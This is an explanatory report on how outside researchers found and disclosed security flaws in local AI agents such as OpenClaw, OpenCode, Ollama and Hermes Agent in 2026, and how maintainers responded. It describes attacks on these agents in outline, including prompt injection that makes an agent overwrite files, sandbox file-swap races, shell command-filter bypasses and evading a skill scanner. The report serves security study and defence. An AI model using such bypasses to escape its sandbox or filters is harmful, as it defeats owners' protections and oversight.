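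The other company, depthfirst, began with the source code. Its scanner traced how the page took an address from the link, saved it and used it, three steps that are safe separately but dangerous together. Mav Levin, the researcher named in CyberInsider's *Critical 1-click RCE bug in OpenClaw enables full system takeover*, investigated the result and combined it with a weakness he had found himself. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) acknowledges that someone else had reported the same bug.

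The two companies' discovery of the same flaw is a small piece of evidence against Rescorla's assumption that different people rarely find the same one. Their methods differed, since one tool examined a running copy and the other read the code. But both companies examined OpenClaw in the weeks when it was the most talked-about agent, and a second person might take much longer to find an obscure flaw in a neglected project.

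In this case, the report led to the fix. Ethiack told the maintainers about the flaw on the evening of 26 January, then wrote a fix at their request and submitted it the next day. The maintainers merged a fix on 28 January, about 51 hours after the report. The control page now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. The design change is modest, and it still depends on the user noticing a wrong address.

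Levin's own finding was that the gateway accepted connections that any website had started in the user's browser. The advisory lists only one fix, the confirmation prompt, so it gives no reason to think that the maintainers closed this weakness at the same time. They later made a related change in version 2026.2.3, which requires users who override the gateway address to supply credentials explicitly, so that OpenClaw does not send stored ones to the wrong place. They thank the contributor victormier for that change.

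Ethiack published its account of the flaw on 29 January, and depthfirst followed on 1 February. The US government's catalogue entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), also dates from 1 February and links to both companies' posts. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) mistakenly calls a SecurityWeek article of 3 February the first public disclosure.

The fix still came before all of these, at least in the public code, but installable releases may have taken longer. *OpenClaw one click RCE vulnerability 2026*, a page on the minor site uinat.pages.dev, dates version 2026.1.29 to 30 January. The release can't have been much later, because OpenClaw's release feed dates the next version to 31 January. If 30 January is right, Ethiack told people to update a day before most could install a finished release.

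The changelog for 2026.1.29 has no entry for the fix, so an owner who read only the release notes would have missed it. According to depthfirst, the flaw affected versions up to 2026.1.24-1, while GitHub's advisory includes everything up to 2026.1.28. The advisory is more credible, since the maintainers merged the fix only on 28 January. Anyone who had installed 2026.1.24-3 for O'Reilly's patch and then read depthfirst's post would have wrongly concluded that the installation was safe.

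### Automated searches in February

AISLE ran its AI system on OpenClaw's code for a couple of weeks, and its findings account for 15 of the 73 advisories public by mid-February. AISLE rated one of the flaws critical, nine high and five moderate.

The critical flaw was in an optional add-on for voice calls. The add-on compared only the end of a caller's number with the owner's allowlist and also accepted a blank number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and use its tools. Most of AISLE's other findings were also ways for an outsider to get around OpenClaw's checks on who could use the agent. On Twitch, a live-streaming service, OpenClaw did not enforce the owner's list of permitted users. For Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, it relied on a display name that a stranger could copy.

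In the changelog for versions 2026.2.1 and 2026.2.2, the maintainers thank AISLE staff, by account name, for fixes to the Twitch list, the voice-call add-on and the approval of Windows commands. Version 2026.2.3 added automated tests for anonymous callers. Those tests may be more useful than the patch, because they can catch the same mistake if a later change brings it back.

Counting credits in the changelog understates how many fixes began with outside reports. Version 2026.2.2 also stopped the gateway from skipping its check on a device's identity before it had validated the caller's token. The changelog entry credits nobody, although AISLE lists this flaw among its findings. Delayed publication makes counting harder too, since GitLab's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) dates the advisory for this flaw to 17 February, about two weeks after the release that fixed it.

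In these releases, the maintainers responded to AISLE's reports by repairing the parts of OpenClaw individually. They did not make a general redesign, such as one identity check shared by every part, so the next add-on could repeat the error.

Companies with blogs attract more attention than other contributors who do similar work. Version 2026.2.1 has seven entries marked "Security", and only one credits an AISLE employee. Of the four such entries in version 2026.2.3, three credit victormier. A history of OpenClaw's security based only on company announcements would omit most of this work.

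Endor Labs, which also sells code analysis, took a similar approach to AISLE. Its AI tool read the source code and traced data from places an outsider could influence to operations that could do harm. Peyton Kennedy then built a working attack for each finding to make sure that the danger was real. The company found seven flaws and described six of them on 18 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* lists them:

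| Part of OpenClaw | What was wrong | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway tool | Server-side request forgery | 7.6 |
| Image tool | Server-side request forgery | 7.6 |
| Urbit login | Server-side request forgery | 6.5 |
| Telnyx phone service | No check on who sent a notification | 7.5 |
| Twilio phone service | A check that an outsider could bypass | 6.5 |
| Browser uploads | Path traversal | High, but no score |

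In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a program to contact an address that the outsider cannot reach directly, such as a private service on the owner's network. OpenClaw's developers were already working on this problem. Version 2026.1.29 strengthened how the program fetches web addresses, and 2026.2.1 blocked private addresses when it fetches media files. Version 2026.2.2 extended the protection to skill downloads and to requests to outside media-analysis services. The developers had also tightened verification of Twilio messages in 2026.1.29. For these kinds of flaw, Endor Labs mostly found places that the existing defences did not cover.

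The seventh flaw, which led to a new default, was in the OpenClaw tool that lets the model edit files by applying patches. If the owner had set up a sandbox, the tool blocked writes outside it. Without a sandbox, the normal arrangement for anyone running OpenClaw directly on a computer, the tool did not check where it was writing, so a harmful instruction could overwrite or delete files anywhere the agent had access.

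An attacker still had to get the language model to request the harmful edit. Kennedy (2026) reports in *AI SAST Finding* that nine of ten methods failed because the model refused, answered in text without using the tool, or removed the dangerous part of the file path. The tenth worked, but Kennedy warns that results may vary between runs. The model's behavior had been the only barrier in the default setup, whereas ordinary code that checks the path gives the same result every time.

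Kennedy's tool found the flaw on 3 February, and Endor Labs reported it two days later. The maintainers fixed it on 14 February in version 2026.2.14. A new setting, on by default, keeps the editing tool's changes inside the agent's working folder unless the owner turns it off. The report led directly to the fix, but the maintainers had already done similar work in version 2026.2.1, which added a path check to the tool that sends files in messages.

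### Four sandbox flaws in April

By April, outside researchers were finding weaknesses in OpenClaw's defences. Cyera, a data-security company, reported four flaws privately through GitHub on 22 April. It credits its own researchers and does not say whether they used a scanner. Each flaw helps an attacker who already has some influence over the agent, for example through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection, but none lets a complete outsider into OpenClaw.

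Two of the flaws were in OpenShell, a sandbox that OpenClaw can use to contain the agent's work. OpenShell checked that a file was inside the permitted area, then opened it in a separate step. In the brief gap between these steps, an attacker could swap the file for a link to something outside the area. One flaw let the attacker read files (severity score 7.7), and the other let the attacker write them (9.6).

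Another flaw, scored 7.8, was that a program running on the owner's machine could claim to be acting for the owner, and OpenClaw accepted the claim without checking it against the program's credentials. The fourth flaw, scored 8.8, was in the allowlist for shell commands. A command could pass inspection and still reveal passwords or keys when it ran, because the shell interpreted the text differently from the code that had inspected it.

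Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how an attacker with code running inside the sandbox could use the two file flaws and the ownership flaw at the same time to steal data, gain the owner's powers and leave something behind for later. The attacker does not need to use them in sequence, although Cyera's name for the four flaws, "Claw Chain", suggests otherwise. The fourth, the allowlist flaw, matters only on installations that use the allowlist. Even so, the combination is worse than the separate scores suggest, because a sandbox is supposed to limit the damage after another defence has failed.

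The repairs ranged from a stricter check to a change of design. For the command allowlist, the maintainers tightened the existing inspection. For the file flaws, they made OpenShell hold on to the file it has checked, so that nobody can substitute another before it is used. For the ownership flaw, they removed the faulty assumption instead of adding a test for one way of abusing it. OpenClaw no longer relies on what a program declares about itself, and the server now issues the token that identifies the owner.

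Cyera's report almost certainly prompted these changes, since the project merged the fixes and published all four advisories on 23 April, the day after receiving it. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* gives the fixed version as 2026.4.22, which is dated the day before the merge. The release may simply have shipped after the date in its number, as 2026.1.29 apparently did.

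Complete dates are available for three of the repairs that followed private reports:

| Flaw | Report | Fix in public code | Public advisory | Finder's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-page link (Ethiack) | 26 January | 28 January | By 1 February | 29 January |
| File-editing tool (Endor Labs) | 5 February | 14 February | 19 February | 19 February |
| Four sandbox flaws (Cyera) | 22 April | 23 April | 23 April | 15 May |

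Three cases are too few to show that the project became faster, and Ethiack had supplied its own fix. But they show that owners could not rely on any single source of news. In January, Ethiack's post came out before the first dated record of an advisory. In the April case, Cyera waited until 22 days after the advisories to announce the flaws. Its announcement, *Claw Chain* (2026), urged organisations to install the fixes within 24 hours.

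## Case reports from other local agent projects

OpenClaw's maintainers added a fix to the public code within one to nine days for the three private reports with complete dates. Other projects had similar flaws but often took much longer to answer the people who reported them. The table covers reports to three of these projects. OpenCode is a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is a personal agent much like OpenClaw. Ollama runs language models on the user's own machine, so a local agent can use it in place of a commercial service.

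| Report | First sent | First reply | Fix | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode: open local server | 17 November 2025 | None to the finder's email | Version 1.0.216 | 12 January 2026 |
| OpenCode: interface loaded from outside | 29 December 2025 | By 20 March 2026 | None by 25 March | Public from the start |
| Ollama: Windows updater | 27 January 2026 | One acknowledgement, undated | None by 10 May | 29 April |
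| Ollama: memory leak | 2 February 2026 | 25 February | Shared with the finder on 25 February | 1 May |
| Hermes Agent: skill scanner | 24 April 2026, to a flaw database | None recorded | Version 0.15.0 | 23 May |

These cases can't show how often projects respond this slowly. People wrote about the OpenCode and Ollama reports partly because the maintainers had not answered, while a flaw fixed within a day may leave only an advisory that few people read. stack.watch's *Hermes Agent Nousresearch Hermes Agent* (2026) counts 41 CVEs for that agent in 2026 and gives each a score and a date, but doesn't include how long the finder waited for a reply.

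### OpenCode's open server

Until version 1.0.216, OpenCode started a web server with no password on the user's machine every time it ran. Any program on the machine could send shell commands to this server. So could any website the user visited, because OpenCode had relaxed the browser rule that normally restricts what one site can do with another's server. The project's advisory, *Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (thdxr, 2026), rates the flaw "high". OpenClaw's control-page flaw similarly let a stranger use the owner's browser to reach a program that accepted only local connections.

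The person who found the OpenCode flaw emailed a security address on 17 November 2025 and got no reply. The advisory came out eight weeks later. On Hacker News, OpenCode maintainer thdxr explained that the address belonged to a different repository and that nobody monitored it. The main repository had no proper security policy. According to thdxr, the team fixed the flaw as soon as it heard about it. Outsiders can't check that, but if it is true, the delay came from an unread mailbox, not a decision to put the report off. A second message through another channel might have saved weeks.

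Publicity led to promises of wider changes. "We've done a poor job handling these security reports," thdxr wrote, adding that the team was seeking advice, funding for a bug bounty and some audits. But the attention was partly luck. AlexAltea's Hacker News post about the same flaw, *OpenCode AI coding agent hit by critical unauthenticated RCE vulnerability*, drew three points and the reply "Probably nothing", although AlexAltea had reproduced the attack.

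The maintainers stopped arbitrary websites from reaching the server, turned it off by default and added an optional password. One commenter complained that anyone who turned the server on was still at risk. The maintainers later accepted that risk in OpenCode's trust model, under which owners are responsible for securing the server and any functionality it provides "is not a vulnerability". The server still runs without a password and only displays a warning. But the new default protects everyone who never wanted a server, probably most of the people at risk.

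### What OpenCode's users noticed

Hobbyists and office workers found another problem while trying to use OpenCode, which has an experimental web interface as well as its terminal display. On 29 December 2025, paperclover complained on the issue tracker that the local server fetched this interface from app.opencode.ai and revealed the paths of the user's project folders to that site. *OpenCode Network Guide* (voodisss, 2026) collects this complaint and later ones. People behind corporate firewalls found that the interface would not load, and a user on a closed network traced the failure to the part of the server that passed requests on to the outside site.

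The complaints reached a wider audience on 17 March 2026 in a thread on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run their own models. Users there questioned whether OpenCode was "truly local", according to CoClaw's *Local-First Is a Boundary Claim, Not a Purity Label* (2026).

A code audit could easily have missed this problem, because the code was doing what its developers intended and no check was missing. Users noticed it when a program they expected to run locally didn't work without the internet. They also pointed out that the developers could change the interface between releases. An audit of one release doesn't cover a page that the developers may replace the next day. The problem affected security as well as privacy. A commenter in thdxr's thread observed that the January repair still gave OpenCode's own domain full access to the local server, so anyone who took over that site might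 have been able to control users' agents.

The users made mistakes too. An earlier version of voodisss's guide claimed that OpenCode had no privacy policy and that the installed program contained two analytics services. On 25 March, voodisss corrected both claims and apologised. The services' names appear in the repository only in a build script and in the code for a separate cloud dashboard. Watching the running program's connections would avoid this mistake, which is easy to make when searching the source for those names. The corrected guide also clarifies that users' prompts don't pass through the web interface's outside connection.

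Users wrote several fixes themselves. One five-line patch, submitted on 6 February, would have let owners choose a different address for the interface. Another contributor reviewed it and found a bug but had no authority to approve it, and no maintainer had reviewed it by late March. A more popular patch put the interface inside the program, and a tester confirmed that it worked without a network. The maintainers replied that they were interested in doing this work themselves. The contributor DroganC submitted one fix six times because a bot kept closing it for not following the project's template.

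On 20 March, a maintainer responded to a proposed offline mode, "We ofc need to ship something with this shape". The Reddit thread was three days old, so publicity may have helped, but the proposal had arrived only that day. Since the users had filed their complaint as an ordinary issue, it had no severity score or disclosure deadline, and the maintainers had to prioritize it against everything else in the queue. In rbanffy's thread *OpenCode* on Hacker News that month, one commenter said there were more than 1,800 open code contributions. Another linked to a fork whose author claimed to have removed the outside connections. A fork lets users act without waiting for the maintainers, but whoever runs it has to copy over every later security fix.

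### Two reports to Ollama

In early 2026, two companies reported serious flaws to Ollama within a week. Ollama quietly fixed one but had not published a fix for the other when the finder's deadline passed.

Cyera, the company that later found OpenClaw's four sandbox flaws, reported that a faulty model file could make Ollama read beyond the data it was supposed to load. An outsider could use this to obtain prompts, API keys (passwords programs use for online services) and other contents of the program's memory, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft*. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.1 and estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable over the internet. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so the owners of those servers had presumably opened them to others.

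According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* (2026), Cyera's Dor Attias reported the flaw on 2 February, and on 25 February Ollama acknowledged it, shared a fix and asked him to obtain a CVE identifier independently. The next day, Attias warned that operators would remain exposed if Ollama released the fix without calling it a security update. According to threatroad's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama did so anyway, and the changelog for version 0.17.1 didn't mention the flaw.

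Attias then asked MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, for an identifier on 2 March and again on 26 March, but got no answer. In late April, Attias asked Echo, which can also assign identifiers, and received one two days later. Echo published the flaw on 1 May, 65 days after Ollama shared its fix.

Ollama shares responsibility for the delay with MITRE, which didn't respond for weeks, and Cyera, which could have published its own warning sooner. But Ollama could have moved faster by publishing an advisory on GitHub without waiting for an identifier. OpenClaw's maintainers published advisories for four other flaws the day after Cyera reported them. The flaws were different, but Cyera reported both sets, so the contrast probably has more to do with how the two projects handle reports than with how Cyera writes them.

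The other report concerned Ollama's updater for Windows. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, explains that this updater did not check whether a download was authentic, although versions for other systems did. It could also save a file outside the intended folder. Since Ollama updates itself silently on Windows, an attacker who tampered with the download might install a malicious program without the user noticing.

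The security company Striga sent these findings to Ollama's published security address in late January and got no reply from it. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* (2026) reports that a maintainer answered once from a personal address and then went silent. After five weeks, CERT Polska took over the coordination. It published the flaws on 29 April, just after Striga's 90-day deadline. Borecraft (2026) found no published fix by 10 May. Ollama had answered Cyera that same winter, so its maintainers were reading at least some reports, but it is unknown why they dropped this one.

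The maintainers' silence also made the public record less useful. CERT Polska listed versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as vulnerable because those were the ones tested. OSV's *CVE-2026-42248* notes that the maintainers never supplied the affected range and that other versions might also be vulnerable. Striga later found the same faulty code in every release up to 0.22.0. A tool that relied on the listed range would have wrongly reported version 0.18 as unaffected.

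The attack on Windows users relied on automatic updates, which are on by default, so turning them off offered some protection. But users who did so had to install the memory leak fix by hand, and Ollama's release notes didn't indicate that it was urgent.

### Flaws that developers call intended

Some reports lead to arguments about whether the behaviour is a flaw. Hermes Agent's scanner, Skills Guard, searches new skills for suspicious phrases before the owner installs them. Eric-i (2026), in *NousResearch hermes-agent 2026.4.23 Injection (CWE-74)*, showed that adding words inside a phrase could get a malicious skill past some of the scanner's patterns. Eric-i submitted the finding to VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database, on 24 April. VulDB accepted it on 23 May, and it received a CVE identifier.

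By July, the project's written rules excluded this kind of report. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." The policy treats Skills Guard, prompts for the owner to approve commands, and similar filters as useful protection against accidents. Nous Research welcomes reports of ways around them as ordinary issues but does not issue advisories for them. It may have written this rule after Eric-i's submission, although the April 2026 *Hermes Agent Security Policy* already required reporters to explain which trust boundary an attack crossed.

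According to GitLab's entry for this flaw, the vendor "did not respond in any way", but the entry also links to a change in Hermes Agent's code and lists version 0.15.0 as fixed. The project therefore seems to have fixed something that would not count as a vulnerability under its later policy. This is consistent with the policy, which invites improvements to the filters, but the entry doesn't show whether the finding prompted the fix.

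Nous Research has a good technical reason for its rule. A list of forbidden phrases will always have gaps, and publishing an advisory for each one could make more serious warnings easier to miss. But by default, Hermes Agent runs commands directly on the owner's machine without a sandbox, so owners who keep that setting rely heavily on the filters for protection. Under the policy, using the default setup with untrusted material, such as web pages or incoming email, is unsupported. Reading web pages and email is a large part of what people want a personal agent to do, so many owners may be using an unsupported setup without knowing it.

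The policy does cover attacks by people who have no permission to use the agent. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hermes-Agent package* (2026) includes one example, a flaw fixed in version 0.16.0. Hermes Agent checked where ordinary web requests came from but skipped the check for WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that both sides can keep sending messages. A hostile website could therefore send commands or read what appeared in the terminal. OpenClaw and OpenCode made the same kind of mistake with connections from the owner's browser.

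A larger dispute concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024, and many agents and coding tools now use it. An arrangement called STDIO lets an application start an MCP tool as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it directly. The application has to run a command to start the tool.

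Researchers at OX Security objected that MCP's official software libraries run any command they receive without checking it. If an application lets an outsider influence the command, the outsider can run programs on that machine. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected". According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, that word is Anthropic's only statement on the record. By OX's account, Anthropic also argues that STDIO is secure by default and that developers must check their own input.

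The disagreement is over whether running the command is a flaw, which depends on who can choose it. If only the owner can, the feature is working as intended, but the application has a serious flaw if a stranger can supply the command through a web form or a model can supply it after a prompt injection. Anthropic's reported position is therefore reasonable for a single, carefully written application.

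OX's best evidence is that so many developers made the same mistake. Its research led to more than ten CVEs rated high or critical, in products including Langflow, Flowise and the agent framework Agent Zero. That is a good argument for making the libraries harder to misuse, even if they work as designed. For instance, they could require each developer to list the programs an application may start. This might prevent the error in products nobody has examined, as Anderson suggested a new compiler could do for stack overflows. It would also break some existing setups, and a permitted program may still do harm if an outsider controls its instructions. The figure of 200,000 servers is weaker evidence, because a server is in danger only if someone other than its owner can influence the command.

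For now, each application's developers are responsible for the repairs. Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, so it may no longer be able to change the standard on its own.

### Reports without a public outcome

For many reports, too little becomes public for outsiders to judge how the developers responded. A company that sells a closed agent can pay the finder a bounty and change its product without publishing an advisory or requesting a CVE. Users may then never learn of the flaw, and outsiders have no public code in which to look for the fix.

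For *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, the research arm of the Chinese security company 360, used an AI agent to examine OpenClaw and ten related products. The report lists 23 flaws, 19 of them outside OpenClaw. Seven of those 19 were failures to check who was allowed to do something, a weakness that also recurred among OpenClaw's messaging adapters. Nanobot had seven flaws, more than any other product, though it may only have been searched more thoroughly.

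360 reported every flaw to the developers and to Chinese national databases. To prevent misuse, it removed the product names from its detailed examples and gave no dates for replies or fixes. It is therefore unclear whether, or how quickly, Nanobot's developers fixed any of its seven flaws.

One of the anonymous examples shows how a fix can fail to reach users. A business product included its own copy of OpenClaw, and its latest release at the time still had a flaw in how OpenClaw controlled access to the canvas, because the product's developers had not updated to the patched version in time. Customers who read every OpenClaw advisory would still have been exposed, because they depended on those developers to install the fix.

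## Advisory databases and scans of live installations

Advisory databases give a fuller picture than case reports of where outsiders find faults in an agent, because they also include hundreds of flaws that nobody publicised. Scans of the internet and of skill marketplaces show what advisories leave out: how people have set up their agents and what they have installed on them.

### Where OpenClaw's flaws were

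Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 OpenClaw advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the program at fault. They describe three waves: 73 advisories by 16 February, 150 in the rest of that month, and 247 from March to mid-April. The pace peaked in late February at more than 12 a day, then fell to about five.

They call the first wave a coordinated audit, but the credits AISLE checked suggest instead that many people were searching a newly famous program at once.

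The researchers also compared the full set with a February snapshot of 190 advisories. Subtracting the snapshot from the full set gives a breakdown of the 280 advisories that came later.

| Part of OpenClaw | February's 190 | All 470 | The later 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 21.1% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
| Messaging channels | 18.4% | 25.3% | 30.0% |
| Command policy | 24.2% | 16.4% | 11.1% |
| Tools | 21.1% | 14.7% | 10.4% |
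| Sandbox container | 8.9% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Plugins and skills | 3.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| The model's context | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Other | 0% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

The command policy, the rules that decide which shell commands may run, fell from first to third in number of advisories, although its total rose from 46 to 77. The gateway and the messaging channels accounted for 59% of the later advisories. The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 54 of its 121 advisories rated high or critical.

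One reason may be that OpenClaw kept adding messaging platforms. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a hostile blog post about a smaller set of records, describes a similar shift. In February, most of the flaws could each be ended with a single fix. By April, most were permission checks missing from integrations with other services, whose developers had to write those checks by hand each time. But reporters may also have moved on to the gateway and the channels because others had already searched the command policy thoroughly, or because their tools were better at detecting missing permission checks. The shares alone can't show how much each of these explanations contributed.

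### One mistake, many advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues' main finding is that OpenClaw handled decisions about whom and what to trust separately in each component. The same mistake in several components therefore produces several advisories, and fixing one component doesn't fix the others.

Of the 35 messaging-channel advisories in the February snapshot, 13 came from trusting a name that its owner could change. Another ten came from failing to confirm that a notification came from the messaging platform. The Telegram adapter had an automated test confirming that it admitted people by username, so the flaw passed testing as a working feature. The fix reversed that test, but owners had already filled their allowlists with usernames, so the maintainers also had to write a repair tool that looks up each person's permanent number.

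The command filter shows how one wrong assumption can keep producing flaws. The filter judged a command by its text, but the text doesn't always reveal what the shell will do with it. Between 22 and 24 February, the maintainers fixed three ways around the filter:

- The shell joins certain broken lines back together. The filter read the break differently and could miss a second command inside the first.
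- Some programs bundle many small tools, including a shell. The filter remembered that the owner had approved the bundle, not the tool inside it, so one approval could cover almost any command.
- Many programs accept shortened names for their options. The filter blocked a dangerous option only if someone spelled it out in full.

Each repair fixed only its own case and left the assumption in place. Two months later, Cyera reported another command that passed inspection and did something different when it ran. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that the filter could work out how the shell will interpret a command, which is difficult, or that OpenClaw could run approved programs directly, without a shell to reinterpret the text. Running programs directly would remove this group of flaws, but commands that need a shell's features would no longer work.

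The number of advisories is a poor measure of how much was wrong, because every advisory counts equally. One concerned a shortened option name. Another concerned OpenClaw's sandbox, which passed its settings to Docker, the software that runs the container, without checking them, so a bad setting could give the agent control of the machine outside the container. The sandbox fix added 691 lines and removed six, because there had been almost no defence to repair.

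The diagnosis is best supported for the command filter and the changeable names, where the researchers compared the code before and after the fix. Most of their detailed analysis uses the February snapshot, so it is less certain that scattered checks also explain the later 280.

### Other AI software

OpenClaw could be a special case, since it was a weekend project that became popular before anyone had reviewed it properly. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier and broader group of 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model software. It found no new kind of coding error. The most common error was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. Unsafe deserialization means rebuilding stored data in a way that can run code hidden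 in it.

The researchers found these advisories by searching for keywords, which also caught some unrelated software. They checked the 133 packages involved and found that 84 were built around language models. Those 84 accounted for 226 of the advisories.

Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* gives more recent figures, from 1,352 advisories for Python packages in the first half of 2026. OpenClaw isn't a Python package, so its advisories aren't included. AI software's share of the advisories rose from 16% in January to 34% in June. Costa rated 71% of the AI advisories high or critical, against 45% of the rest.

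The agent framework PraisonAI had 120 of the 347 AI advisories, including 38 published on one day. Many follow the same format, tracing outside input line by line to a dangerous operation, so Costa thinks someone was auditing the code systematically. All 120 list a fixed version. The cluster probably reflects when somebody examined PraisonAI more than how it compares with projects nobody has examined.

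Costa therefore recalculated the trend without PraisonAI. AI advisories still grew 2.9-fold, from 16 in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects. PraisonAI doesn't explain that growth, but a general increase in searching for flaws might. As with Rescorla's data on operating systems, nobody recorded how much effort went into finding them. Costa's employer, Safety, sells a vulnerability database, although the counts come from public records that others can check.

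About a third of the AI flaws in the Python data were failures to check who was making a request or what that person was allowed to do, which does support one conclusion from OpenClaw. In ordinary web software, the most common flaw was cross-site scripting, at 15%. Shifat and colleagues found more injection than missing permission checks, but their advisories cover different software and an earlier year, so the difference doesn't show that injection became less common.

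### Why the totals disagree

Anyone who asks how many flaws OpenClaw has had will find several answers:

| Date in 2026 | Total | What the total includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 255 | Advisories on the project's own page | Gooding |
| 15 April | 470 | Advisories | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 6 May | 413 | CVE records that name OpenClaw | flyingpenguin |
| Early May | 113 | Advisories in GitHub's central database | flyingpenguin |
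| 15 May | 602 | Published advisories | Zhang and colleagues |
| After 26 September | 638 | CVEs for OpenClaw and related products | stack.watch |

Timing explains some of the difference. flyingpenguin dates a batch of 39 advisories to 17 April, two days after Suwansathit and colleagues stopped counting. If none of the 39 had appeared earlier, counting for two more days would have raised the total by about 8%.

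The choice of database can greatly affect how many advisories a study counts. A project can publish an advisory on its own page before it reaches GitHub's central database, and GitHub reviews only some of the records there. Gooding cites a study by researchers at Brazil's Fluminense Federal University, who found that GitHub had reviewed about 8% of more than 288,000 advisories. Unreviewed advisories don't trigger GitHub's automatic alerts. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites trackers that had recorded more than 100 OpenClaw advisories and more than ten CVEs by April, when Suwansathit and colleagues had counted 470 advisories.

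CVE identifiers caused a separate dispute. By early March, 170 OpenClaw advisories had no CVE identifier. VulnCheck, a company that can assign them, asked to reserve identifiers for all 170 because its customers wanted to track the flaws. One OpenClaw maintainer answered, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE rejected the request because CVE reservations are meant for individual flaws, not for everything from a popular project.

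By 6 May, VulnCheck, an outside company, had nonetheless assigned 376 of the 413 CVEs that flyingpenguin counted. This greatly narrowed the gap that Gooding described in March. Other AI projects still have advisories without CVEs. Costa found that 20% of AI advisories for Python packages had no CVE, compared with 10% of other Python advisories.

Duplicates, by contrast, inflate totals. The security company Corgea lists OpenClaw entries whose titles begin "Duplicate Advisory". Records are also harder to find because OpenClaw has had three names, and some entries still use "clawdbot". The security engineer Jerry Gamblin built *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) to reconcile the databases every hour, and it recommends searching under all three names. Even so, a copy of the tracker from 11 March shows the figure "11" at the top of a list of about 80 published CVEs. stack.watch's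 higher total also includes flaws in ClawHub, a website that is not part of the program on the user's machine.

Some fixes never appear in an advisory database. A message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, quotes figures from Anthropic, which had been using AI to search open-source software for flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of fixes for 97. Of those fixes, 88 had a CVE or an advisory and nine had neither. Nearly 1,500 of the reported flaws had no known fix. Most of these projects are not agents, but the figures show that a count of advisories can fall far short of the number of flaws finders and maintainers already know about.

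The number of credited reporters can also be misleading. A post on flyingpenguin argues that the 17 April batch came largely from one automated tool, even though the April advisories credit 21 accounts. GitHub's records do credit 20 advisories to an account marked as a tool. The rest of the argument is weaker. For example, the post treats the credited account KeenSecurityLab as a placeholder, although the Chinese company Tencent has a well-known research team of that name.

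### Counting exposed machines

Scanners count exposed agents by contacting addresses across the internet, usually on OpenClaw's default port, and checking the replies for signs of the program. These counts vary far more than the advisory totals.

The first report, which MITRE (2026) dates to 25 January, was of hundreds of exposed control pages. Six days later, Censys, which scans the internet continuously, put the number above 21,000 in *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026). According to Penligent, the security-rating company Bitsight found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. Its competitor SecurityScorecard then reported 40,214 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*). SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) covered that research on 9 February.

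SecurityScorecard's count soon passed 135,000, The Register reported in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. Penligent mentions a later report of 220,000, and AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list with 250,586 entries. The highest figure, 500,000, comes from a VentureBeat article that Claw Times reposted, and Li and colleagues date that figure to late March. But a search of Censys's data on 31 March, described in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), found 63,070.

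Differences in method explain part of this range. Censys and SecurityScorecard recognise OpenClaw from features of its replies, such as web headers and security certificates. A search on Shodan, another scanning service, finds only machines whose replies include the software's name. CyberDesserts warns that the two methods can give results that differ by a factor of a thousand on the same day.

A scan's total also depends on whether it counts installations or internet addresses. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses, so counting addresses would have lowered its total by more than a quarter.

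How a scan treats old results may matter most. CyberDesserts counted only machines that had answered since 30 March. A live dashboard's total can grow indefinitely if it adds new machines faster than it removes those that have gone offline or changed address. This may be how SecurityScorecard's figure more than tripled within days. The number of reachable machines is unlikely to have fallen from 500,000 to 63,070 in about a week, so the larger figure almost certainly included entries that a stricter count would exclude.

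Scan counts do not show whether public warnings reduced the number of exposed installations. CyberDesserts reports a 53% fall between February and the end of March and gives the warnings some of the credit, but it compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys's 63,070. Censys's own counts have tripled since 31 January, though it may have improved its detection in that time, so exposure may not have risen either.

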